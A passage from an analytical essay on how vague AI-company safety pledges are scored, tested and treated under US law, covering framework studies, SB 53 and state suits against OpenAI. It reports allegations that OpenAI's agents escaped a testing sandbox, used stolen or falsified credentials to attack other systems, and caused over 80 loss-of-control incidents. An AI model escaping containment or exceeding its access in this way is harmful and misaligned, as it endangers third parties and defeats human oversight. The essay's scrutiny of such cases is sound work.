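If Amazon published good figures for every risk, its score on the criterion would rise from 25% to 100%, but its total would rise by only about 1.6 percentage points, from 18% to just under 20%. People would need those figures to check its main promise not to deploy a model above a threshold without appropriate safeguards. A total score is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular pledge is testable.

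The method is better at detecting changes. When xAI revised its draft framework in August 2025, it replaced "would" with "may" in many places and lost points on several criteria. The February draft had committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the August version said "we may notify". Google DeepMind lost points in the same way between the second and third versions of its framework. The second version set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024, while the third refers only to "historical rates". The third also replaced three named internal councils with the "appropriate governance function" that critics later complained about.

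One researcher first scored three of the four groups, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then checked the results, and the team discussed disagreements until few remained. The team published its reasons for every score, which lets readers challenge them, but did not report how often the scorers initially disagreed. Some results also differ between sections of the paper. For example, G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, gets 38% for governance in the results and 42% in the discussion. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

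The study also has two stated limits. A company can score well for having a threshold even if it sets the threshold far too high. And the scores cover only the text of the frameworks, so they cannot reflect that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

### Turning White House promises into yes-or-no questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had kept its commitments. Seven AI companies made the eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

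The commitments filled three pages but included no criteria for success. The researchers split them into 30 short phrases and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator. In the seventh commitment, for example, the companies agreed to "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children", along with managing risks in general. The researchers made four indicators from this commitment, one for each quoted item.

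A question such as "Does the company empower its trust and safety team?" is as vague as the promise it came from, so the researchers also needed a rule for answering it. A company passed if it identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed. Adobe failed because it described an AI ethics engineering team but gave no clear evidence of the team's power. The rule is clearer than the question, though it can still be hard to judge whether resources are "adequate."

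The researchers refined these rules as they discovered where they disagreed. This is a common way to build a coding scheme, but it means they had seen some of the evidence before they decided what would count.

After months of work to turn the promises into questions, two members of the team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which the paper calls substantial. But when there are only two possible answers and each is right about half the time, two people guessing would agree on about half the cases, so this result was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The paper names ambiguous wording in the commitments as a core source of the disagreements, which the whole team then settled by discussion.

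OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, 13.3%. The average was 53.3%, although the abstract of the published version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%. These figures weight every indicator equally. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead lowers the average to 49% and moves Microsoft ahead of Google into third place.

Four indicators concern labelling AI-generated sound and images, and companies whose models generate neither got all four points automatically. Anthropic was one of these companies, and without those points it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%, instead of 80%.

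### Why silence counted as failure

A company got a zero if its documents fell short or if the researchers found none. The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and journalism. A company that got a zero may therefore have kept its pledge without publishing enough to show it.

This rule was severe, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven in private and scored close to zero on them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend the rule on the grounds that the companies had made the promises publicly and had often spoken in favour of transparency. Also, if silence counted as compliance or were left out of the calculation, a company could improve its score by publishing less.

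The rule matters most for securing model weights, where the results were worst. Companies have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail, since a thief could use the information. But Anthropic stated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described controls on access, apparently without revealing much that would help a thief. The other companies could probably have disclosed a similar amount.

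The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir. The text lists it among eleven companies that scored 0%, but the chart of scores gives it 100%, which raises the average across 16 companies by about six percentage points. The researchers may at some point have given Palantir automatic points for having no models of its own to protect, as they did with labelling, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

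The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signer's own best. The researchers scored each company's leading model at the end of 2024. If a smaller company's model never passed the threshold in the version it signed, some of its zeros may be for promises that did not yet apply.

### Grades from a panel

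The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is broader and leaves more to judgment. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas, and sent it to seven outside experts. The experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew about and chose how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

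Only four of the 37 indicators concern the content of safety frameworks. The institute took these four from SaferAI, along with much of the evidence, but its own experts did the grading. They gave Anthropic's framework a B-, which sounds far better than SaferAI's score of 34%. The two results are not directly comparable, because Anthropic rewrote its policy between the two assessments, but much of the gap must come from the groups' different views of what makes a good framework.

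The rankings differ too. Meta beats Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, 21% to 20%, because Meta describes its threat scenarios and monitoring more explicitly. The institute's experts rank Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, both on frameworks and overall.

| | SaferAI | White House study | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | The text of safety frameworks | Public evidence of action | Text, actions and test results together |
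| Scale | 65 criteria, 0 to 100% | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Letter grades in six areas |
| Highest | Anthropic, 34% | OpenAI, 83.3% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest | Cohere, 8% | Apple, 13.3% | Mistral, F |
| What a low score means | The framework lacks the clause | The researchers found no evidence | The experts were unimpressed |

An expert panel can notice things that a checklist misses, such as a framework that has every expected heading but little under any of them. But outsiders can't check the panel's result, and because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, they can't see whether the experts agreed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for their safety frameworks, although neither has published a full one. The institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, so those grades don't measure how specific the companies' pledges are.

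The institute also concludes that reassuring public statements from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ so much from the companies' commercial conduct that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This judgment is about the companies as a whole. The experts did not track individual pledges to see whether they were kept.

### Election pledges, privacy policies and climate reports

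Political scientists have tracked individual pledges for decades, and they start by excluding many statements. Under a definition Terry Royed introduced in 1996, a statement in a party's manifesto is a pledge only if it commits the party to an action or outcome that an observer could objectively check. "We will cut income tax by two points" qualifies, but "We will stand up for working families" does not, even if the party means it. Researchers then search laws, budgets and statistics to label each pledge as fully kept, partly kept or not kept.

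*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed, Naurin and colleagues, 2017) used shared definitions of this kind to study more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. It found that many governing parties keep most of their pledges, especially when they govern alone. But this finding covers only pledges specific enough to check, so a party whose broken promises were mostly vague would still appear to keep its word.

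AI researchers could borrow the middle label, "partly kept". The White House study allowed only two answers. It had to give Meta full credit for protecting children because the company worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. "Partly kept" would have described Meta's record better than either answer.

Research on privacy policies keeps the vague statements and classifies them. In *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (2016), Reidenberg, Bhatia, Breaux and Norton divided vague terms into four types: conditions ("as needed"), generalisations ("typically"), modal verbs of possibility ("may") and imprecise quantities ("some"). They also developed a score for comparing the vagueness of whole policies. All four types are common in safety frameworks, so the list would be easy to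 apply to them. Its main weakness is that it doesn't detect missing details. For example, "We will publish the results" contains none of the four types but gives no date.

Climate researchers Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and Webersinke trained a language model called ClimateBERT to find paragraphs in company reports that contain climate commitments and to label each as specific or non-specific. A company's "cheap talk" score is the share of these paragraphs that are non-specific, so a report with 20 such paragraphs, 15 of them non-specific, scores 75%. They applied this method to 14,584 annual reports that large companies published between 2010 and 2020.

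ML-Promise, a dataset that Seki and colleagues released in 2024, has labels that match the parts of a pledge more closely. It contains passages from companies' environmental and social reports in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. People labelled whether each passage contains a promise, whether it includes evidence, how clearly the evidence relates to the promise (clear, not clear or misleading), and when a reader could check the outcome. In PromiseEval, a 2025 competition, teams competed to build software that assigns the same labels.

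Such software could sort thousands of pages of AI policy quickly. The label for timing would be particularly useful, because journalists could use a list of pledges due in the next two years to plan when to ask companies about them. But "promise verification" is a misleading name, because the labels describe only what a company wrote about its own promise. A company that invented its evidence could receive the best label in every category, so someone would still have to find out whether it had done the work.

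### Do companies break vague pledges more often?

No study of AI companies appears to have tested whether specific pledges are kept more often than vague ones. Stelling and colleagues leave the connection between strong commitments and practice to future work.

Combined with the White House study, their results seem to suggest that companies with more specific frameworks also tend to show more evidence of keeping their White House promises. Across the eight companies that appear in both studies, the correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.85. Anthropic and OpenAI score highest in both, and Nvidia and Cohere score lowest.

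That evidence is weaker than it looks, because there are only eight companies and the two studies concern different promises. Most importantly, companies score higher in both studies for publishing detail. A company with a large policy team will probably write a fuller framework and also publish more about what it has done, whether or not it keeps its promises any better.

Within the White House study, the pattern partly reverses. The researchers singled out the seventh commitment, on safety research, privacy and children, as the clearest case of vague wording. Companies averaged 55% on it. They averaged only 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, which is much more concrete, and 17% or 23% on securing model weights. Vague promises can be easier to keep, because almost any step in the right direction will do. Eleven of the 16 companies passed on "protecting children".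 (Vagueness did not always help. Only two passed on empowering their trust and safety teams, and none on helping citizens understand AI.)

The best evidence that vague wording goes with worse conduct comes from climate research. In *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (2024), the ClimateBERT researchers found that companies with more cheap talk, meaning a higher share of vague commitments, also had faster-growing emissions and more negative news coverage. This doesn't show that they broke more pledges, because a company can let its emissions grow without breaking a promise to "work towards a sustainable future". Business growth might also explain the link, by leading a company both to pollute more and to avoid exact targets. Still, the result suggests that a high share of vague commitments is a warning sign about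 a company's conduct, at least on climate.

A direct comparison is difficult because the answer depends on how researchers count the pledges that nobody can judge. Suppose companies make 100 precise pledges and 100 vague ones, with these invented results:

| | Precise pledges | Vague pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 72 | 24 |
| Broken | 18 | 6 |
| Nobody can tell | 10 | 70 |
| Share broken, of those anyone can judge | 20% | 20% |
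| Share broken, if silence counts as failure | 28% | 76% |
| Possible share broken, of all 100 | 18% to 28% | 6% to 76% |

The same conduct could lead to three different conclusions, depending on how pledges are counted. A journalist who counted proven breaches would find three times as many among the precise pledges, and might conclude that the companies making them were less trustworthy. A researcher who followed the White House study's rule would conclude that companies break vague pledges nearly three times as often as precise ones. A political scientist would discard most of the vague pledges and find no difference between the two kinds.

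The arguments over individual AI pledges resemble the journalist's count. Critics could prove that xAI's model had exceeded its numerical limit on dishonesty, but not that OpenAI had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Companies that write clearly will therefore tend to look worse on a list of proven violations. The evidence so far shows that vague pledges are harder to check, but not whether companies break them more often.

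A better study would collect pledges on the day companies publish them. One group of coders would rate how specific each pledge is, without knowing what happened next. Later, a second group would decide whether the company had kept it, with "partly kept" and "cannot tell" as separate answers. The researchers would then compare vague and precise pledges from the same company on similar subjects, so that differences in size or general honesty between companies would not explain the results.

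The second group would need access to the companies' internal information, because otherwise most of the vague pledges would again be marked "cannot tell". Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. If those evaluators could use it to check old pledges as well as new models, they could begin to determine whether the vague pledges were kept.

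## How the law treats vague statements

A state attorney general can sometimes force a company to hand over the internal records that researchers lack. But vague wording can end a case before anyone reads those records, because US law on misleading statements usually requires a company to have said something definite enough to be false.

A café can legally advertise "the best coffee in the world" even if its coffee is terrible. The claim is puffery because no test could settle it and customers don't take it literally. But if the café advertises that it roasts its beans every morning when it buys them ready-roasted once a month, it has made a false statement of fact.

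Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", and in 2000 a federal appeals court ruled on the case. The judges thought the slogan was puffery on its own. But Papa John's had also run advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough, and the judges found that these gave "better" a specific and misleading meaning. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the slogan affected what anyone bought. Similarly, "robust safeguards" may be puffery in a mission statement but a factual claim next to a list of tests the safeguards supposedly passed.

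### The test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Its 1983 policy statement on deception sets out three steps:

1. The company must have said, left out or done something that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually misled, or that the company meant to mislead them.
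2. The FTC considers how a consumer acting reasonably would understand it. If a company is addressing a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
3. The misleading point must be material, which here means likely to affect what consumers do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and so are claims about health or safety.

Suppose a company writes, "Our experimental models have no access to the internet," while its engineers know that some of them do. The sentence is false, a reasonable reader would believe it, and it concerns safety, so it probably fails the FTC's deception test. If the company had written, "We test our models responsibly," the FTC would struggle to say what a reasonable reader had understood, which is the second step of the test.

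The FTC treats ambiguity more strictly than vagueness. If reasonable consumers could read a sentence in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. Intent also matters much less to the FTC than to a reader deciding whether to trust a company, so a careless writer can be as liable as an evasive one for the same sentence.

The FTC has used this test on precise promises about technology. In 2014 it acted against Snapchat, which had told users that their messages would "disappear forever", although recipients could easily save them in several ways. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. In 2024 DoNotPay, which called its service "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC took that phrase as a claim that the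 service could do a lawyer's work, even though it sounds like a slogan, and said the company had never tested whether it could.

This test is harder to apply to a safety framework than to an advertisement. Few people read a safety framework before subscribing to a chatbot, so a company could argue that a vague sentence in it did not affect customers' choices.

### What investors may rely on

Investors can sue over false statements if they bought shares at a price those statements had inflated. Courts also dismiss these claims when the statements were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. Two cases from the same federal appeals court show which statements it considered too general.

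Cigna, a health insurer, told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements", and its code of ethics stressed the importance of integrity. After a regulator penalised the company for serious failures in its Medicare business, its share price fell and shareholders sued. In 2019 the court dismissed the case (*Singh v. Cigna*) and called the statements in the code of ethics a textbook example of puffery.

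Jinkosolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, had been more specific. When it sold shares in New York in 2010, it described its waste-treatment equipment and the staff who monitored pollution around the clock. According to the shareholders who sued, the equipment was already failing to prevent serious pollution. In 2014 the court let their case proceed (*Meyer v. Jinkosolar*), although the company had never promised perfect compliance. The judges compared Jinkosolar to a business that tells investors about its sprinkler system without mentioning that the sprinklers don't work.

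US financial regulators have also acted against specific claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. It found that Delphia had said it used clients' data in its machine-learning models when it did not.

### Why general wording is safer

Cigna and Jinkosolar both told investors that they took compliance seriously, but only Jinkosolar, which explained how, had to keep defending itself in court. These cases give lawyers good reason to replace a specific statement such as "staff monitor every experiment around the clock" with a vague one such as "we are committed to strong oversight".

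Saying nothing can be legally safer than making a vague statement. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* that a company does not violate the main rule against securities fraud by staying silent, but can violate it by telling half the truth. Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who eats a whole cake. He is silent if he doesn't tell his parents, but tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert.

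Pledges about the future are harder to challenge in court than descriptions of the present. Under California law, a promise is fraudulent if the person making it does not intend to keep it. A company that sincerely promises to pause and changes its mind two years later has not committed fraud on that ground, though it may have broken a contract if there was one. Federal law also protects many forecasts to investors if the company adds meaningful warnings. This protection does not apply to a company's first sale of shares to the public, so an AI company preparing for one has an extra reason to check its promises or make fewer of them.

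Courts have good reasons to tolerate puffery. If companies could be sued over every flattering adjective, they would say even less, and judges would have to decide what "best" means. But the same tolerance covers reassurances about dangers that readers cannot check.

### What SB 53 changes

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the central part of SB 53, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so these companies can no longer say nothing. The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limit this duty to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and make the most computation-heavy models.

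The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company defines its capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, and manages the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

The law also bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Fortune (2026) gives the threshold for a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

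A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances, so the exemption protects honest uncertainty better than carelessness. It covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework and breaks it is not protected. This limit matters for disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the public version with the original.

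Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025), a violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption, and made assessments of internally used models confidential. For any company that counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so a developer may fear the publicity more than the fine.

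SB 53 sets no standard for how specific a framework must be. The company has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and "we apply appropriate mitigations" might satisfy that. The duty to comply with the framework can encourage vague wording, because vague promises are harder to break. The table applies both kinds of law to three invented statements.

| Statement | Under deception law | Under SB 53, if it is in the company's framework |
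|---|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of our work" | Probably puffery | Almost nothing to comply with |
| "We have robust monitoring" | Depends on context; risky if there is little or no monitoring | A clear breach only if monitoring is absent or plainly poor |
| "Staff review every alert within one hour" | Deceptive if the company knows that they don't | A breach if staff miss the hour |

The law does push companies to be clearer on one point, by requiring them to describe how they decide when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new public report. Google's argument over Deep Think was about a similar question. The legislature let companies set the threshold for a new report, but they will find it harder to choose a method after a launch if they have to describe it in advance.

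### How detailed a framework should be

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a group of researchers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The report describes SB 53 as a bargain. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies get the power to verify what the companies claim. (Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic or OpenAI, and one to the California office that receives companies' risk summaries.)

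Officials need more detail to verify a company's claims than to trust them, because they cannot verify that mitigations were "appropriate" without first deciding what counts as appropriate. But if California demanded many exact figures now, companies might choose figures they were certain to meet. A sensible compromise would be to let each company choose its own thresholds but require it to say what results would cross them.

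New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, which Ziosi says SB 53 inspired. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped that ban and moved the law closer to California's, which requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. Although "unreasonable" is vague, a court could have applied it to any company, whereas a duty to follow a framework holds each company only to what its own framework requires.

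The European Union asks for more precision. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. A threshold defined only as "meaningful" assistance would be hard to reconcile with that commitment. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

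The Code requires more exact text than California does, but it gives the public less to read. Companies send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The second option might have left Californians with no text to hold a company to. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a year later, after the Hugging Face incident, the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed.

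### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. The suit followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked another company's systems. Bonta's claims are unproven, and no court has decided whether OpenAI misled anyone.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* challenges OpenAI's public assurances about how it tested its models. The introduction paraphrases those assurances, so their exact wording may be important later.

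| What OpenAI assured the public, in the state's paraphrase | What the state alleges | How easily a court could test the assurance |
|---|---|---|
| It monitors its models robustly | OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face | "Robust" is vague, but a complete lack of monitoring would contradict it |
| It tests models in secure sandboxes, fortified well enough to stop them breaking out | OpenAI knowingly used a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" | An escape alone doesn't show that the statement was misleading; knowledge of the flaws might |
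| It keeps experiments under strict control and constant oversight | OpenAI lacked proper oversight and moved ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient | "Constant" is nearly absolute, so one long gap would contradict it |

OpenAI could cite Cigna to defend "robust" and "secure" as puffery. Bonta could cite Jinkosolar and argue that OpenAI described its precautions while knowing they did not work. If the earlier report that no monitoring was running on the escaped model is correct, it would help the state's case on the first assurance.

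The state also relies on incident counts. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. That disclosure could be honest if OpenAI presented the 27 as examples, but not if it claimed the list was complete.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. His reported comments do not address whether the company's earlier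 assurances were accurate. Bonta also disputes that OpenAI has cooperated, alleging that it answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

### Two old laws and one absent one

Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state generally needs to show only that the public was likely to be deceived. The public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

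In Vinyas's (2026) summary of the complaint, *Vinyas's Shortform*, the allegedly misleading safety statements and the agents' alleged use of stolen or falsified credentials count as fraudulent acts. Building very capable models without matching safeguards counts as unfair, and the break-ins and the risk of more count as a nuisance.

The unfairness and nuisance claims don't depend on what OpenAI promised. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying at a press conference, "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." So even if a court dismissed every assurance as puffery, part of the case could survive.

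SB 53 does not appear in the complaint's caption or among the legal grounds that Vinyas lists. Bonta has not publicly explained why, but the older laws have some advantages. SB 53 provides for fines, while Bonta also wants court orders, repayment and the surrender of profits. SB 53's ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk, and the July attack caused nothing close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Unfair Competition Law has neither that limit nor SB 53's good-faith exemption.

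The older law can also apply to documents outside a company's legal framework. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted article, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to build the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for. OpenAI has named a different document as its framework under SB 53. If the court accepts the state's theory, the older law will still cover a stricter promise that a company leaves out of its legal framework.

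OpenAI could respond that research posts and policy documents are public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made that argument when it was sued over press releases and letters defending conditions in the factories that made its shoes. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that the statements could count as commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to people who might buy its products. The case later settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

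The fine under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 400 violations by one defendant would equal SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But courts can count a very large number of violations. In an earlier California case over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, the courts counted roughly 240,000 separate communications as violations, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million at $1,250 per violation.

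Vinyas notes that the state's request is "somewhat underspecified". Other states have asked for specific remedies, such as a halt to developing new models until third parties have verified the safeguards. An order to use "adequate" safeguards would have the same problem as OpenAI's "sufficiently", although a judge would decide what "adequate" meant.

### Florida's suit

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive Sam Altman on June 1, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that its product was safe, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. These claims are also unproven.

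PPC Land quotes two kinds of statement that Florida attacks, a general one that uses the phrase "core to our mission" and one about protections for teenagers. The claim about protections is the better target because a court can examine whether they existed and worked. The general phrase resembles Cigna's code of ethics, though Florida could argue, as Pizza Hut did, that the specific claims around it gave it a definite meaning.

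### Musk v. OpenAI and promises too loose to enforce

Contract law requires a promise to be more definite than deception law does. A court must be able to tell whether someone broke the promise and what remedy would be fair. "I will sell you my car for $5,000 on Friday" is definite enough, unlike "I will treat you well."

Vague wording was one of the main issues in Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI, which he co-founded and helped to fund. In 2024 Musk sued over what he called the "Founding Agreement", under which he said OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He had no single signed contract with those terms, so he relied on emails, conversations and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI stated in the certificate that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The hedges "seek to" and "when applicable" allowed OpenAI to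 keep a great deal secret without contradicting that statement. OpenAI replied that no founding agreement existed.

Musk dropped that case and filed another in federal court, where he also argued that his donations had created a charitable trust. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She considered it debatable whether the emails and other writings amounted to a contract or a trust. OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued too late, a defence that can succeed even when the promise is definite.

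The trust argument matters because charity law tolerates vague purposes. People can leave money "for the relief of poverty" without defining poverty, and an attorney general can still object if the trustees spend it on themselves. A mission to benefit humanity may therefore be too vague to enforce as a contract but still limit what a charity does with its assets.

### Whose reading wins

Courts have rules for choosing between readings of an unclear contract. The best known, *contra proferentem*, is to interpret the contract against the party that wrote it. If an insurer writes that it covers "storm damage" and the customer could reasonably take that to include a flooded cellar, the insurer may have to pay. The reason is that the insurer could have written more clearly, and the customer usually had no say in the wording.

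California's Civil Code includes this rule, but applies it only to uncertainty that the other rules have not removed. Courts first consider the ordinary meaning of the words and try to give every part of the document some effect. Giving every part some effect supports the strict reading of OpenAI's disputed table.

Under another of the earlier rules, California courts interpret an ambiguous promise to mean what the person making it believed the other person took it to mean. This rule fits public pledges particularly well, because a company that knew its readers took "we will pause" as a firm promise could not later rely on a looser meaning that it had privately intended.

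Grammatical rules are less dependable. Under the "last antecedent" rule, a qualifying phrase normally applies only to the item just before it, so "Bring a coat and an umbrella if it rains" would require a coat in any weather. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a law about earlier convictions for "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". Six justices held that "involving a minor or ward" described only the third crime. Justice Kagan dissented, pointing out that someone who hopes to meet an actor, director or producer "involved with the new Star Wars movie" would not be satisfied with an actor from another film.

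These rules don't automatically apply to a safety framework, because publishing one doesn't usually create a contract with readers. A framework could become part of a contract if a customer's agreement refers to it, and courts have sometimes treated employee handbooks as binding on employers. Under deception law, the FTC's rule on sentences with two meanings leads to a similar result.

SB 53 requires companies to follow frameworks they wrote themselves, which raises a new question about how courts should read unclear wording in them. Reading it against the company would discourage loopholes. But courts are also reluctant to punish anyone under a rule that did not give fair warning, and OpenAI could argue that an ambiguous table gave none. That argument is weaker than usual because OpenAI wrote the table. No court appears to have decided the question.

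Judges have experience with organisations that interpret their own rules, because federal agencies do it regularly. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court said that judges should accept an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable. The reading must also reflect the agency's considered judgment, so judges should not accept one that the agency adopted for convenience in a lawsuit or one that unfairly surprises people. The decision doesn't cover companies, but a court could borrow its approach to judge a clarification like OpenAI's release-day note.

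## A procedure for testing a pledge

On the day a company publishes an unclear pledge, readers can do much of the interpretive work that a judge would do only after somebody sued. They need only the text and perhaps an hour.

1. Find the sentence in the original document and copy it, with its date.
2. Fill in the eight parts of a pledge, from who will act to who may change the terms. Where the text gives nothing, write "nothing" instead of a sensible guess.
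3. Write down an event that would clearly break the pledge. If no such event comes to mind, the statement is probably not a commitment, and the test can end here.
4. Write out every reasonable reading. Then think of something that is likely to happen and check whether the readings disagree about it.
5. Look for exceptions, including in footnotes, definitions and companion documents, and for whoever may change the pledge.
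6. Name the evidence that would show whether the company kept its word, and who can see it.
7. Ask the company which reading it means, and keep the answer with its date.

The third step is to ask what would break the pledge. A landlord who tells a tenant "I take repairs seriously" can leave a leak unrepaired indefinitely without breaking his word, but one who says "I'll send a plumber this week" has broken it if nobody has come by Sunday night. This step is the quickest filter, so a reader in a hurry can use it first to rule out most of the sentences in an announcement.

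The fourth step stops readers from arguing about differences that don't matter. If plumbers only come on weekdays, it doesn't matter whether "this week" ends on Saturday or Sunday. OpenAI's disputed table would have failed this step long before GPT-5.3-Codex. Anyone who wrote out the two rules in April 2025 and asked "what if OpenAI can't tell whether a model is autonomous?" would have found the problem.

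### Three measures from November 2026

In his second essay on pacing, dated November 30, 2026, Amodei announced several voluntary measures at Anthropic, three of which are worth testing. The company had delayed pretraining its next model (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text). It would wait 14 days before using a new model for research on making AI more capable. It had also paused general releases until it had better misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests.

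Readers who skipped the first step could easily have tested the wrong promise, because news reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) correctly reported that the six-week delay applied to training. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) led with the separate pause in releases. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) described a delay in training under a headline about a release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) confused the two measures and reported that a release would come six weeks late. Someone who relied on that article might look for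 a new model in January, although Anthropic had said only that it would start training one then.

The table uses Amodei's own words where he gave any.

| | Pretraining delay | 14-day wait | Release pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Does what | "Delayed the pretraining" | "Will not apply that model to research" on capabilities | "Paused the general release" |
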